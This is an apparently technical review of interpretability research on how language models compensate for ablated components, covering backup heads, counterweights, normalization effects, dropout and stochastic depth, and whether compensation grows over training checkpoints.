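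Rushing and Nanda found a head in GPT-2 Medium whose direct effect shrank when they added three times its output to its input. Other heads reinforced themselves instead. A backup head could work like the first if its output falls when an earlier head has already copied the name. It would then copy more when the earlier head is missing, and no part of the network would have to detect damage.

Dormant backups pose a problem for anyone trying to map a circuit, which Gong and colleagues illustrate with a small example. Let q be 1 while the main path works and 0 after its removal, and let a be the activation of a backup. The output is

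z = z_base + [q + (1 − q) × a] × w

where w is the contribution that the answer needs. While q is 1, the backup's activation has no effect on the output, so ablating the backup changes nothing and it looks like an irrelevant component. Once q is 0, the backup supplies w. No score based on the activation, gradient and separate ablation of this one component in the intact model can distinguish it from a component that never matters.

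Conditional co-ablation, their two-stage search for backups described earlier, gets around this. The score for a candidate u, given a removed set S, is

comp_u(S) = E(δz_(u|S)) − E(δz_u)

Here δz_u is the change in all the logits when u alone is missing, and δz_(u|S) is the further change from removing u after S. The function E takes the variance of each change across the vocabulary, giving more weight to tokens to which the intact model assigned high probability, and averages it over prompts. A positive score means that the candidate became more important after removing S. The calculation doesn't use the right answer.

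Gong and colleagues used the conditional co-ablation score to rank the 141 heads that remain after removing the Name Movers. They judged the ranking by how often a known backup head ranked above another head. Conditional co-ablation reached 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best standard attribution method applied to the intact model. Measuring importance only after the removal gave 0.758, so most of the improvement came from comparing the heads' importance before and after the removal.

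The earlier control with the wrong heads, which lowered this figure to about 0.40, was strict. The researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the Name Movers in the damage they caused, the size of the change in the output, and their depth in the network.

The backups are easier to detect in the intact model than the comparison with 0.665 suggests. A simpler measurement, which tracks how closely the size of a head's output follows that of the Name Movers, reaches 0.93. Unlike the toy backup, which is fully dormant, the real backups are already active on the same prompts. However, this measurement isolates their function less well, because removing the heads it selects reproduces the effect of removing the known backups less closely.

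Only four of the method's eight top-ranked heads are among the eight known backups. Gong and colleagues also tested whether high scores predicted measured repair in other circuits. The correlation was positive in 11 of 12 cases but averaged only 0.12. In eight other models, the induction heads the method selected completed a circuit better than randomly chosen heads, but they beat the models' next-strongest induction heads in only five.

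The sign of the score helps distinguish backup heads from suppressing heads. If a head takes over some of the ablated head's function, removing it makes more difference after the ablation than before, so its score is positive. If it merely suppresses the answer less, removing it makes less difference, so its score is negative. Ranking heads by the change in their direct contribution finds the known backups slightly more accurately, at 0.971, but it also repeatedly selects the main copy-suppressing head. The evidence therefore favors the view that backup heads partly restore the lost function, which they could already perform.

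### Compensation as a fixed response

Ahmad and colleagues argue that compensation is already present in the intact network as a fixed relationship between components, and that ablation only makes it visible. They reject the idea that one component stays inactive until another fails. An ordinary ablation cannot test this, because one measurement before and one after fit both a switch that turns on and a response that grows steadily with the size of the loss. The researchers therefore removed the signal in steps, using the dose scale described earlier.

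They studied true/false judgments in four models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, one or two neurons, the "core", carried between 53% and 57% of the effect on the verdict. They then looked for other units that might respond, mostly neurons but also directions inside attention heads, and chose those whose output weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. They fixed the list before changing any doses, and 81 of the units on it lay downstream of a core.

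At each dose, the researchers measured a unit's contribution by giving it the activation it would have had on the partner statement, with the core at the mirror-image dose, and recording how much of the margin for the right verdict disappeared. They found that the contribution roughly followed a straight line:

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r × λ

As before, a dose λ of 1 leaves the core's signal intact, 0 removes it and −1 reverses it. Unit r's contribution is an affine function of λ. It equals own_r at a dose of 0, and its slope γ_r measures how strongly it depends on the core.

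One neuron in the Mistral model has an own_r of about −0.39 and a slope of about −0.40. In the intact model, it lowers the margin by 0.79. When the core's signal is removed, it lowers the margin by only 0.39, and when the signal is reversed, it has almost no effect. Removing the signal changes only the neuron's input, but this produces 0.40 of compensation even though the neuron still pushes against the correct verdict.

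Other units switch from opposing the right verdict to supporting it. They can do this without any change in what they do, although the switch looks more like recruitment. The fitted line for one Gemma neuron goes from −0.85 in the intact model to −0.20 at a dose of 0 and +0.46 at a dose of −1. At −1, the core pushes the model toward the wrong verdict, so a neuron that always subtracts part of the core's signal pushes toward the right one.

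Of the 81 units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of them, which Ahmad and colleagues call counterweights. The other 16 were relays, which pass on the core's signal and so add to the damage when that signal disappears. This ratio applies only to the units they chose, because they built the list around words for truth and falsity instead of sampling the network at random.

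Further tests suggest that these relationships are properties of the trained network, not artifacts of the experiment. Units tended to respond more strongly when what they read closely matched what the core writes. This match, calculated from the weights alone, had a rank correlation with response strength of 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. It could not be used to determine the sign of the slope, so distinguishing a counterweight from a relay still requires an intervention.

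The same responses existed before instruction tuning, the training that turns a language model into an assistant. In Mistral, the compensating units restored about a quarter of the lost verdict before tuning and about a tenth after it, although the total effect on the verdict was much larger in the tuned model.

The evidence that the response is gradual is stronger than the evidence that it is a straight line. Ahmad and colleagues fitted straight lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at the halfway points, where the lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variance, depending on the model. A slightly curved line did better, as did joining neighboring measurements. Beyond a dose of −1, the response leveled off. Within the tested range, the results are still evidence against a sharp switch in these units, which matters more for the argument than whether the response is exactly straight.

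The researchers also applied their method to the Mary circuit. They gave two of the three Name Movers graded amounts of the activation they would have had with the names swapped, and examined ten heads in later layers. Seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. These were five backups, the remaining Name Mover and the main copy-suppressing head, whose slope of −0.89 was seven times as large as the next. A second suppressing head at first gave a curved response, because much of what reached it came through the main one. Its response became nearly straight when the researchers controlled both routes.

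### Are the backups really counterweights?

Gong and colleagues describe backups that activate after an ablation, while Ahmad and colleagues describe components that oppose the answer in the intact model and oppose it less after an ablation. Their measurements of the Mary circuit conflict less than these descriptions do. As a group, the backups already added 0.57 to the margin for "Mary" in the intact model, and they added more after the ablation. They were therefore neither dormant beforehand nor good examples of opposition.

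The confusion comes partly from how Ahmad and colleagues define a counterweight. They use the term for any unit with a negative slope, including one that never opposes the answer. For example, a head with an own_r of 0.3 and a slope of −0.1 contributes 0.2 in the intact model and 0.3 once the main signal is gone. It is a counterweight under their definition, but most people would call it a backup.

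The affine law therefore can't show whether a network rebuilds a function or only stops opposing the answer. Telling these apart also requires knowing the sign of the component's contribution before the ablation. A component whose contribution starts negative and moves toward zero is opposing the answer less, while one whose contribution starts positive and grows is providing more of the support that the network lost. In the Mary circuit, the main copy-suppressing head fits the first description and the backups taken together fit the second, though individual backups may differ. The two teams also measured contributions differently, since Gong and colleagues used direct effects for the tripling, while Ahmad and colleagues let later components respond.

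The studies also used different interventions. Zeroing three heads deletes their output, while exchanging the names in two heads replaces a correct signal with an incorrect one and leaves the third head able to respond. Even an ordinary mean ablation fell outside the range in which the law holds in 40% of sentence pairs for one of the two Name Movers and in 8% for the other. The dose study could therefore have missed a component that responds only to a large loss.

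Two of the backups in that study had slopes close to zero. They may be largely unrelated to the two Name Movers that the researchers changed, or they may respond only to a larger loss. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out a component that is inactive in the intact model and activates only under ablation. They also tested the Mary circuit in only one small model. Their evidence supports a standing response in most of the units they examined, which is a narrower claim than their proposal that compensation in general has this single explanation.

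Even a component that switched on suddenly would only be applying a fixed rule, like the backup in McGrath's toy network. Neither account therefore requires the network to represent the outcome that the recovery preserves.

### Why the estimates for normalization differ

The same differences in method help explain why one team attributes about 30% to normalization and another at most 4.5%. As the table shows, the percentages are shares of different things. The figure for Gong and colleagues comes from their finding that the backups kept about 80% of their growth in importance when normalization could not respond.

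| Study | Intervention | What the percentage is a share of | Normalization's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushing and Nanda | Resampling one head on ordinary text | The head's direct effect on one token's logit | About 30% |
| Gong and colleagues | Zeroing three Name Movers | The backups' growth in importance | About 20% |
| Ahmad and colleagues | Reversing the core's signal, at up to several times its normal strength | The change in three selected neurons' contributions to a margin | At most 4.5% |

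The 4.5% comes from one of the strongest reversals. At normal signal strength, the largest share was 0.6%. In half of the cases Ahmad and colleagues checked, normalization would have changed the neuron's contribution in the opposite direction from the change they observed. Rescaling also could not have turned opposing neurons into supporting ones, because a negative contribution multiplied by a positive number stays negative.

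Normalization compensates less for a reversal than for a deletion, because deleting a component tends to shorten the residual stream, while reversing its signal puts something of similar or greater size in its place. In the Gemma and Qwen models, the stream grew longer on true statements as the researchers increased the dose. Ahmad and colleagues accept that normalization contributes to compensation when experimenters delete components, and say that their check does not apply to those experiments.

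The size of the normalization effect also depends on which score is measured. A 2% rescaling adds 0.2 to a logit of 10 but only about 0.05 to a margin of 2.57 between two names' logits, because both logits grow and most of the increase cancels out. Both teams' measurements are valid, and a single model could show a large normalization effect by one method and almost none by the other. But this also weakens the case for a single explanation of compensation. The experiments that established the phenomenon deleted components, and in those experiments normalization can raise a score without any coupling between units.

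Gong and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that something besides rescaling happens in the Mary circuit. They repeated the ablations while holding the normalization factors at their intact values. The score for identifying the backups rose from 0.941 to 0.983. The other heads' apparent growth in importance fell below zero on average, so rescaling had been making unrelated heads look like backups. The real backups kept most of their growth, and that remaining growth must have come from changes in what the heads wrote or in how later components used it.

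## Do dropout and regularization explain why networks compensate?

Backup heads, counterweights and normalization explain how a network makes up for a missing part, but not why training produced this response. Researchers first attributed it to dropout, a training method that deliberately disables parts of the network. Dropout is a form of regularization, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. If dropout were the whole cause, compensation would be a learned way of coping with missing parts, and a goal would add little to the explanation.

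### How dropout rewards spare routes

*Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) proposed dropout, which switches off a random half of a network's feature detectors (neurons that respond to some pattern in the input) on each training example. No neuron can then depend on a few particular others being present, so the network learns features that help in many different combinations. After training, all the neurons are active at once.

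Language models have used lower dropout rates. According to *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025), GPT-2, BERT and T5 all used a rate of 10%, while the developers of the more recent LLaMA don't report using dropout. Large models are now usually trained on each text only once, which leaves them little chance to overfit.

Dropout favors backup components because they make failures during training less likely. If an answer depends on one component, and dropout removes that component with probability *p*, the answer fails with probability *p*. If a second component can supply the same contribution by itself, and dropout removes the two independently, the answer fails only when both are missing, which has probability *p*². At a dropout rate of 10%, the second component cuts the failure rate from 10% to 1%.

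Stochastic depth applies the same idea to whole layers. For each small batch of training examples, the method in *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth* (2016) removes a random set of layers and passes their input on unchanged. Layer dropout, or LayerDrop, is another name for this technique, according to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023). The method removes later layers more often, because they depend on the simple features that early layers extract. Korol, Beck and Castrillon (2025), in *Leveraging Stochastic Depth Training for Adaptive Inference*, give the probability of keeping block *l* in a network of *L* blocks as

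p_l = 1 − (l/L) × (1 − p_L)

where p_L is the probability of keeping the last block. If p_L is 0.2, a block halfway through the network is present 60% of the time and the last block only 20% of the time. This is closer to an ablation experiment than ordinary dropout is, since ordinary dropout removes scattered values and not a whole head or layer.

Dropout and regularization both reward a network for losing little when parts are missing, whether or not it compensates. For example, two heads could each supply half of a contribution at all times. Removing one would remove only half of the contribution, and the other would behave exactly as before, so the measured compensation would be zero. Alternatively, one head could supply the whole contribution while a backup compensates by adding more whenever the first is missing. Most studies of dropout measure how well a damaged network performs, which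 doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

### A model that compensates without dropout

Wang and colleagues hypothesized that dropout might explain GPT-2 small's backup heads, but called for more work. In a footnote, they also doubted that training would select for perfectly redundant parts, and thought that parts were more likely to seem redundant when researchers study only a narrow range of a model's behavior. For example, two heads might do the same job on sentences about Mary and John but different jobs on other text. Training would then favor keeping both heads even without dropout.

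The model that McGrath and colleagues studied is a counterexample to the dropout hypothesis. Its developers used no dropout, stochastic depth or layer dropout, and it still compensated strongly. Rushing and Nanda also found compensation in Llama, whose developers did not report using dropout. If they used none, Llama is another counterexample.

McGrath and colleagues write that their result disproves the hypothesis. The result does refute the general claim that networks compensate only because of dropout, but it doesn't show what produced the backup heads in GPT-2 small, a different model that was trained with dropout. It also doesn't show whether their own model would have compensated more if it had been trained with dropout. Comparing the two models' results can't answer these questions, because the models differ in size, training data and much else, and the teams removed different components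 and measured different scores.

An informal test on GPT-Neo, an open language model, suggested to the person who ran it that models trained without dropout compensate less. The test covered four heads in one layer and included no matching model trained with dropout, so it is only weak evidence that dropout amplifies compensation.

### Does dropout make compensation stronger?

A proper test would be to train two language models that differ only in dropout and then ablate components in both. A brief search found no such study. Liu and colleagues came closest when they trained versions of BERT and of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, at dropout rates that included zero, and released the models. The versions without dropout predicted text better and scored higher on tests of grammar and question answering.

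Liu and colleagues also tried to change facts stored in the BERT models. One editing method, which alters the model's weights, succeeded more often on the models trained without dropout. A second method, which alters the model's internal representations, worked about equally well on both. They suggest that dropout makes a network store several independent copies of a fact, so that an edit to one copy leaves others in place. The amplifier hypothesis would predict this, but they didn't look for the copies directly or ablate any components. One of their Pythia models is the same size as the one in which Rushing and Nanda studied normalization and erasing neurons, so other researchers could repeat those measurements on the matched versions.

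The clearest evidence that this kind of training increases robustness comes from image recognition. Korol and colleagues trained a 110-layer residual network, in which each block adds its output to its input, once in the usual way and once with stochastic depth. They then removed blocks in 500 combinations. The network trained with stochastic depth kept much more of its accuracy on average. Accuracy also depended on which blocks were removed. With 37 of the 54 blocks missing, the best and worst combinations differed by almost 50 percentage points.

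Dropout seems to protect a network mainly against losing as many units as dropout removes during training. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) argue that a network needs only enough copies of its information to survive the dropout rate used in training, and gains nothing from making more. They trained small networks to recognize handwritten digits with dropout rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. Some networks were trained on correct labels and others on random ones, which they could learn only by memorizing. All of them tolerated the loss of units up to the rate used in training. Beyond that, the memorizing networks deteriorated quickly, while the networks trained on correct labels were similarly robust whatever their dropout rate. Something other than the dropout rate must have made those networks robust, though the experiment had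 no group trained without dropout.

Dropout can also make a network more robust to damage in one layer and less robust in another, so robustness to losing one kind of component doesn't imply robustness in general. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) added dropout to the last convolutional layer of an image network, switching off half of its channels at a time. Removing a single unit from that layer then did much less damage to the worst-affected class of images, but removing a unit from the layer before it did more damage than in the original network.

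Two other studies of image networks disagree about whether dropout increases redundancy. *RED* (2021), which describes a method for compressing networks by merging redundant parts, reports that dropout raised the share of parameters that one step of the method could remove, though the results varied a lot between runs. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) measured redundancy by training new classifiers on random subsets of the neurons in a network's second-to-last layer. (This is a different Nanda from Rushing's co-author.) In one network, 20% of the neurons were enough to come within 5% of the whole layer's accuracy on a simple task. They expected stronger dropout to increase this redundancy, but it stayed nearly the same at rates from 10% to 80%. Making the layer narrower did reduce it, and they suspect that any sufficiently wide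 layer will be redundant.

Because that study used new classifiers, it shows what information the neurons contain, not how the original network would respond to losing some of them. Training with missing parts probably makes a network more tolerant of similar damage, but whether it also increases compensation in language models is still unknown.

### Components that break during training

McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training sometimes breaks components by accident, even without dropout, and they call this "natural dropout". Gradient descent adjusts all of a network's weights at once in small steps. If a step occasionally broke a component, networks with a second route to the same output would lose less performance, and later steps would have a working route to build on. The network would then have needed the second route during training.

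McGrath and colleagues didn't check whether components do break in this way. Researchers could test this by looking for sudden failures of single heads between closely spaced checkpoints. If the conjecture is right, training with smaller or less noisy steps should break fewer components and so produce less compensation. McGrath and colleagues also mention a rival explanation, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting the features overlap. They don't work out how this would lead to compensation.

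### Networks as collections of short paths

Some robustness may come from the design of the network itself. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, studied the image networks from which transformers inherited the residual stream. If y₀ is the input and f₁ and f₂ are two blocks, the output is

y₂ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀))

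Information can bypass both of these blocks, pass through either one alone, or pass through both, which gives four paths. Each additional block doubles the number of paths, so *n* blocks give 2ⁿ. Deleting a block leaves half of the paths open. In an older design such as VGG, each layer receives only the previous layer's output, so there is only one path.

When Veit and colleagues deleted any one layer of a trained VGG network, its accuracy fell to chance. In a residual network with 54 blocks, deleting one usually made no noticeable difference, although the few blocks that shrink the image mattered somewhat more. Even with ten blocks deleted, the network misclassified only about 20% of images. It also tolerated some reordering of its blocks. The researchers hadn't used stochastic depth or any other special training, so residual networks can work with a layer missing even if they weren't trained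 that way.

Transformers behave similarly. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* reports that deleting any layer except the first barely affected how well a model predicted text. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small could still do the Mary task after they removed any single MLP layer other than the first, but not after they removed all the MLP layers after the first together.

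However, a network with many paths can survive an ablation without compensating for it. In a pure ensemble, removing one member changes the output by exactly that member's direct effect. The others contribute what they always did, and the answer survives because they were already sufficient. McGrath and colleagues, by contrast, observed later layers changing their contributions after an ablation. Veit and colleagues measured only classification errors, so their results don't show whether the remaining blocks changed what they added. The ensemble view explains why an ablated network often still works, but explaining the compensated fraction requires some further mechanism.

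According to *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (Littwin and Wolf, 2016), the ensemble also shifts during training, from mostly fairly short paths to mostly longer ones. A longer path runs through more blocks, so it is more likely to include a deleted one. If anything, this would seem to make a network more fragile as training goes on.

### Iterative inference

Iterative inference would explain why later layers respond to an ablation. On this view, each layer takes the current state of the residual stream as a rough prediction and improves it, and many components do not belong to a fixed sequence of steps in which each depends on the last. Rushing and Nanda describe how this could lead to compensation. An early component writes a signal that some task, such as copying a name, needs doing, and several later heads can do it. The first of them does so and probably also writes a signal that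 the task is complete, which keeps the others from repeating it. If an experimenter ablates that head, the original signal remains but the completion signal is missing, so the next capable head copies the name.

This account fits what Rushing and Nanda found about the backup heads. It also fits the head that contributes less when it receives its own output, though other heads reinforce themselves. More general evidence suggests that models build predictions gradually. The score of the right token usually grows over several layers, and a model can remain fairly accurate without its last layer.

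Rushing and Nanda also list evidence against the hypothesis. Some circuits consist of specialized heads that depend on each other and that the model doesn't repeat in other layers. In the Mary task, for instance, one group of heads detects that "John" occurs twice, and another uses this information to steer the Name Movers away from him. A later head can't easily take over such a step, because the heads that need its result may already have run. Rushing and Nanda conclude that models may do some tasks iteratively and others not. This is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test unless someone can predict which tasks are done iteratively.

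A model in use has no access to the error in its guess, because it isn't given the true next word, although describing a layer as reducing that error can make the layer sound purposeful. Only gradient descent used the error, during training.

### Generalization and spare capacity

Morcos and colleagues connected robustness to ablation with generalization, a network's ability to handle examples it hasn't seen. They reasoned that a network that memorizes its training examples has to use more of its capacity than one that finds a pattern in them, so the memorizing network is more likely to depend on a randomly chosen unit.

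"On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization" reports tests in which more and more units were switched off in networks trained on images with different proportions of random labels. The networks had learned nearly all their training labels, right or wrong, but those with random labels lost accuracy sooner. Robustness differed even with only correct labels. Among 200 networks with the same design and the same correctly labeled images, the five that generalized best were more robust than the five that generalized worst. In another set of 192 networks trained with various settings, robustness and accuracy on new images had a rank correlation of 0.91. One small network also began to lose robustness at about the time it started to overfit.

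These results weaken the link between robustness and the pursuit of an outcome. The networks trained on true labels and those trained on random labels had the same objective and achieved it about equally well on their training examples, but they differed greatly in how much damage they could withstand. The difference came from how much structure the data contained. Batch normalization, which rescales the values inside a network during training, also made networks more robust.

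Zhou and colleagues found that overall accuracy can hide large losses on individual categories. They studied a network that sorts pictures into 365 kinds of places and removed a unit that responded to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Averaging compensation over all tokens can similarly hide damage to a language model.

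### Which components should recover?

None of these explanations requires a network to represent an outcome and act to preserve it. They don't rule this out either, since a network could have a goal and also be redundant. As the table shows, they make different predictions about which ablations a network should withstand. Most of these predictions are inferences from the hypotheses, and the proponents haven't tested them.

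| Origin | Why it needs no goal | Losses the network should withstand best |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Training penalizes errors made with units missing | Scattered units, up to roughly the training rate |
| Stochastic depth | Training penalizes errors made with layers missing | Whole layers, especially late ones |
| Natural dropout | Training steps favor routes that survive accidental damage | Components that break often and are costly to lose |
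| Many short paths | The network adds up the outputs of many routes | Most single layers, but not the first |
| Iterative inference | Several heads respond to the same cue | Heads whose work a later head can also do |
| Generalization | Finding a pattern takes less capacity than memorizing | Randomly chosen units, with no special role for backups |

Rushing and Nanda's impression is that models don't compensate for the loss of induction heads or previous-token heads. A previous-token head copies information about each token to the position after it, where induction heads can use it. Both kinds of head are useful on a wide range of texts, so losing them would do a lot of damage. If networks had acquired backups because training often broke their components, these heads should be among the best protected. The exception fits more easily with iterative inference. Rushing and Nanda suggest that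 a model may always need such basic operations and so have heads dedicated to them, instead of using whichever head is available.

McGrath and colleagues, by contrast, suggest that more important components are more likely to be robust to ablation. The two statements may be compatible, because McGrath and colleagues measured importance by a layer's direct effect on the answer, whereas a previous-token head affects the answer mainly through other heads. The usual measure of compensation largely misses these indirect effects. Rushing and Nanda also describe their observation as anecdotal. To decide between these origins, researchers would need to compare many heads systematically, measuring each head's total effect on the model's predictions, including its effect through other heads, and how much of its function returns after ablation.

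## Does compensation grow during training, and what could make it grow?

The argument for a goal depends on compensation rising from checkpoint to checkpoint, but almost every measurement described so far comes from a finished model. A brief search of preprints found no study that tracks the compensated fraction over a series of checkpoints. The search did not target reinforcement learning, so it could easily have missed work there. In the closest result, Ahmad and colleagues found that a Mistral model made up a smaller share of its loss after instruction tuning than before it. This is weak evidence against the premise, since two measurements can't establish a trend.

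Measuring how compensation changes during training would be fairly easy, because the developers of Pythia released 154 checkpoints of each model and a researcher could ablate the same heads in every one. Until somebody does this, the evidence comes from studies that tracked other things during training, such as which heads do a task or how much damage a network tolerates.

### Heads that change roles

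Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters through 300 billion tokens of training. They tested the models on the Mary task and three others, including choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. At each checkpoint, they looked for the smallest part of the model that kept at least 80% of its performance on a task. They scored each head in that part by how strongly it showed a known behavior.

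Heads that copy the right name, called name movers, appeared after the models had trained on 2 to 8 billion tokens, at about the time the models learned the Mary task. Individual heads sometimes lost their roles later, but performance on the tasks stayed roughly stable. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover at about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion. Toward the end of training, the model's main successor head, which raises the score of "Friday" after "Thursday", stopped doing so just as another head started.

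Tigges and colleagues then tested whether the algorithm also changed when the heads did. They divided the Mary circuit into three steps and measured how much of the effect on each step came from the expected kind of head, as a share of the effect from all the components that could have influenced it. This share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act directly on the answer. It did not shift sharply when heads changed roles.

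Gradient descent changed the weights between these checkpoints to reduce prediction errors, which could explain why this result, more than any other published one, looks like a network preserving a function while its parts fail. If a training step weakened a name mover, the model would make larger errors on sentences about Mary and John, and later steps would strengthen whichever heads reduced those errors. A new head could also become useful first, leaving the old one little to contribute.

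Compensation within a single pass might still help during such a handover, because backups that respond immediately would limit the temporary loss. Tigges and colleagues consider this plausible but leave the mechanism to future work. Their search could also have missed dormant backups, because they measured each component's importance in the intact model.

*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) comes closer to the missing experiment because it reports ablations of attention heads at successive checkpoints. The study tested how models with 14 million and 410 million parameters represent ambiguous words. In the smaller model, removing one head did harm early in pretraining, while removing another head in the same layer did harm later. Someone who tracked only the first head would have seen the network become less dependent on it and could have mistaken this for growing compensation.

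Results from the larger model weakly suggest real growth in compensation. Ablating the chosen heads mainly affected the first twelve layers. By the final layers, the effect was indistinguishable from that of ablating control heads, except at training step 1,000. A network that compensated better for damage as training went on would produce this pattern. However, the effects were very small, and the study measured the quality of representations without calculating direct effects. The heads may simply have had overlapping functions, which is the paper's interpretation.

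### Redundancy over the course of training

Overlapping functions can develop without special pressure to survive damage. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained a two-layer transformer on a matching task. The network received two labeled images, then a third of the same class as one of them, and had to give the matching label. Several of the eight heads in the second layer became induction heads, although the researchers used no dropout.

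After training, removing the strongest of these heads lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, to roughly 98%, so the other seven could together do the task nearly as well without it. Keeping the strongest head and removing the other seven also left accuracy at about 98%. The seven weaker heads were already active in the intact network, so this result does not show that their behavior changed after the ablation. Accuracy was also close to 100% before the ablation, so the margin for the right answer could fall a lot with little change in accuracy.

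Singh and colleagues also trained the network with only one second-layer head active from the start. Whichever head they chose, the network eventually reached the same near-perfect accuracy on its training data but took somewhat longer, so the spare heads seem to have sped up learning. This suggests that redundancy may increase early in training because several heads can reduce the same error and gradient descent improves all of them at once. In the full network, the strongest head emerged first and others followed, which fits this explanation, but the researchers ablated the second-layer heads only after training.

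Removing heads jointly is a better test of redundancy than removing them one at a time. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that ablating any one of four heads in a trained transformer lowered accuracy from 84% to between 60% and 83%, while ablating all four lowered it to 15%. The four separate drops add up to about 37 percentage points, but the joint drop was 69. Ablating four other heads in the same layer did not lower accuracy. If the gap between the joint drop and the sum of the separate drops widened during training, that would be good evidence of growing redundancy, but it would not show whether the surviving heads had responded to the ablation.

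Another measure of redundancy does rise during training. *Learning to Forget Attention* (2026) tests how well a linear formula can predict the output of an attention layer from the residual stream that enters it. If *a* is the real output and *â* the prediction, redundancy is

R = 1 − ‖a − â‖ / ‖a‖

where the bars stand for the length of a vector. A value of 1 means that the prediction is perfect. In a GPT-2 model trained from scratch, redundancy rose from 0.52 after 10,000 steps to 0.72 after 300,000. More of what attention wrote had become predictable from information that was already present. But the researchers fitted the formula themselves, and the network may have no component that performs the same calculation. After an ablation, the information could be present in the residual stream without any later layer being able to use it.

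Robustness to damage doesn't always increase with training time. Morcos and colleagues found that one small network became less robust once it started to overfit. In another of their networks, which classifies small photographs, robustness and error on new images had a rank correlation of −0.73 during training, so the network tended to be more robust when it generalized better.

### A repair that comes from outside the network

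*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) includes a curve, described as "repair", that rises steeply during training. Ravulapalli and Chadha gave Pythia models a list that paired names with one-word tasks, followed by some distracting text, and then asked which task belonged to one of the names. The models often chose wrongly. At the last checkpoint, the 1.4-billion-parameter model was right on only about a third of the trials.

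The researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the right answer from the model's internal state. When the probe's answer differed from the model's, they added a vector to that state, pointing from the model's answer toward the probe's, and ran the remaining layers again. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, this corrected 1.9% of the model's mistakes at an early checkpoint and 66.8% at the end of training. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the share rose from 15.8% to 51.1%.

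The curve measures how well an outside system can correct the network, which is not self-repair. The researchers ablated nothing, so the curve doesn't show how the network responds to losing a component. The failures were the model's ordinary mistakes. A separate classifier, which the researchers had trained on the right answers, chose the correction, and the researchers inserted it. Without the classifier, the model would have kept its wrong answers.

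It is also unclear how much of the rise comes from the network and how much from the probe. To investigate, Ravulapalli and Chadha compared the probe's corrections with corrections toward the known correct answer. The table gives the share of mistakes corrected, calculated from their counts.

| Pythia model | Training step | Correction toward the known answer | Correction toward the probe's answer |
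|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | 1,000 | 3% | 1% |
| 1.4B | 8,000 | 80% | 19% |
| 1.4B | 143,000 | 89% | 64% |
| 6.9B | 1,000 | 13% | 8% |
| 6.9B | 8,000 | 46% | 16% |
| 6.9B | 143,000 | 87% | 55% |

By step 8,000, the later layers of the smaller model could already turn a correction toward the right target into the right answer. Much of that model's later growth in compensation probably came from the probe choosing the right target more often. The larger model's response to correct targets kept improving after step 8,000, so better target choice would not be enough to explain its growth. Ravulapalli and Chadha note that these totals cannot separate better targets from greater sensitivity to the intervention.

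Their study also includes checkpoints from reinforcement learning, where the measured trend depended on when the probe was fitted. They followed a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, another open language model, while its developers trained it with rewards for writing code. The accuracy of a probe fitted before this training fell from 86% to 71% over the run, while that of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 79%. Ablation studies have a similar problem. If a researcher chooses the heads that matter at the final checkpoint and ablates them at every checkpoint, the curve will partly reflect when those heads took on their roles.

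In the stronger sense, "resistance" means that something in the network detects an intervention and acts against it. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) reports a test in which a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model had to identify where researchers had disturbed its activations. Once the model had learned to answer in the required form, its accuracy stayed near chance for most of pretraining and rose only in the last checkpoints. A model can therefore get better at reporting some disturbances during training, but the test measured only the model's answers, so it gives no reason to think that the model counteracted the disturbance.

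### How the numbers can rise without a new route

Compensation could rise across checkpoints even if the network gains no backup and no ability to rebuild what was ablated. The simplest cause would be larger outputs from all the network's components. Suppose a head's direct effect on the right answer grows from 1 to 3 during training, and compensation grows from 0.6 to 1.8. Compensation has tripled, but it still offsets 60% of the head's direct effect, and the uncompensated loss has grown from 0.4 to 1.2.

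This kind of growth is probably common. As models learn the Mary task, the margin between the two names widens, and some components must add more to it. McGrath and colleagues found that compensation closely follows the size of the direct effect in some layers of a fully trained model. If the same holds across checkpoints, compensation will rise whenever direct effects do.

Dividing by the direct effect solves this problem, but the compensated fraction can still grow when the network has gained no new way of producing the answer. In a second invented example, a component adds 2.0 to the right answer's score at both checkpoints, and a counterweight cancels 30% of this at the first checkpoint and 60% at the second. At the first checkpoint, the counterweight subtracts 0.6, so the two together add 1.4. Removing the component also removes the opposition, so the score falls by 1.4 and the formula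 gives compensation of 0.6. At the second checkpoint, the counterweight subtracts 1.2, so the score falls by only 0.8 and the formula gives compensation of 1.2. The compensated fraction has doubled from 30% to 60%.

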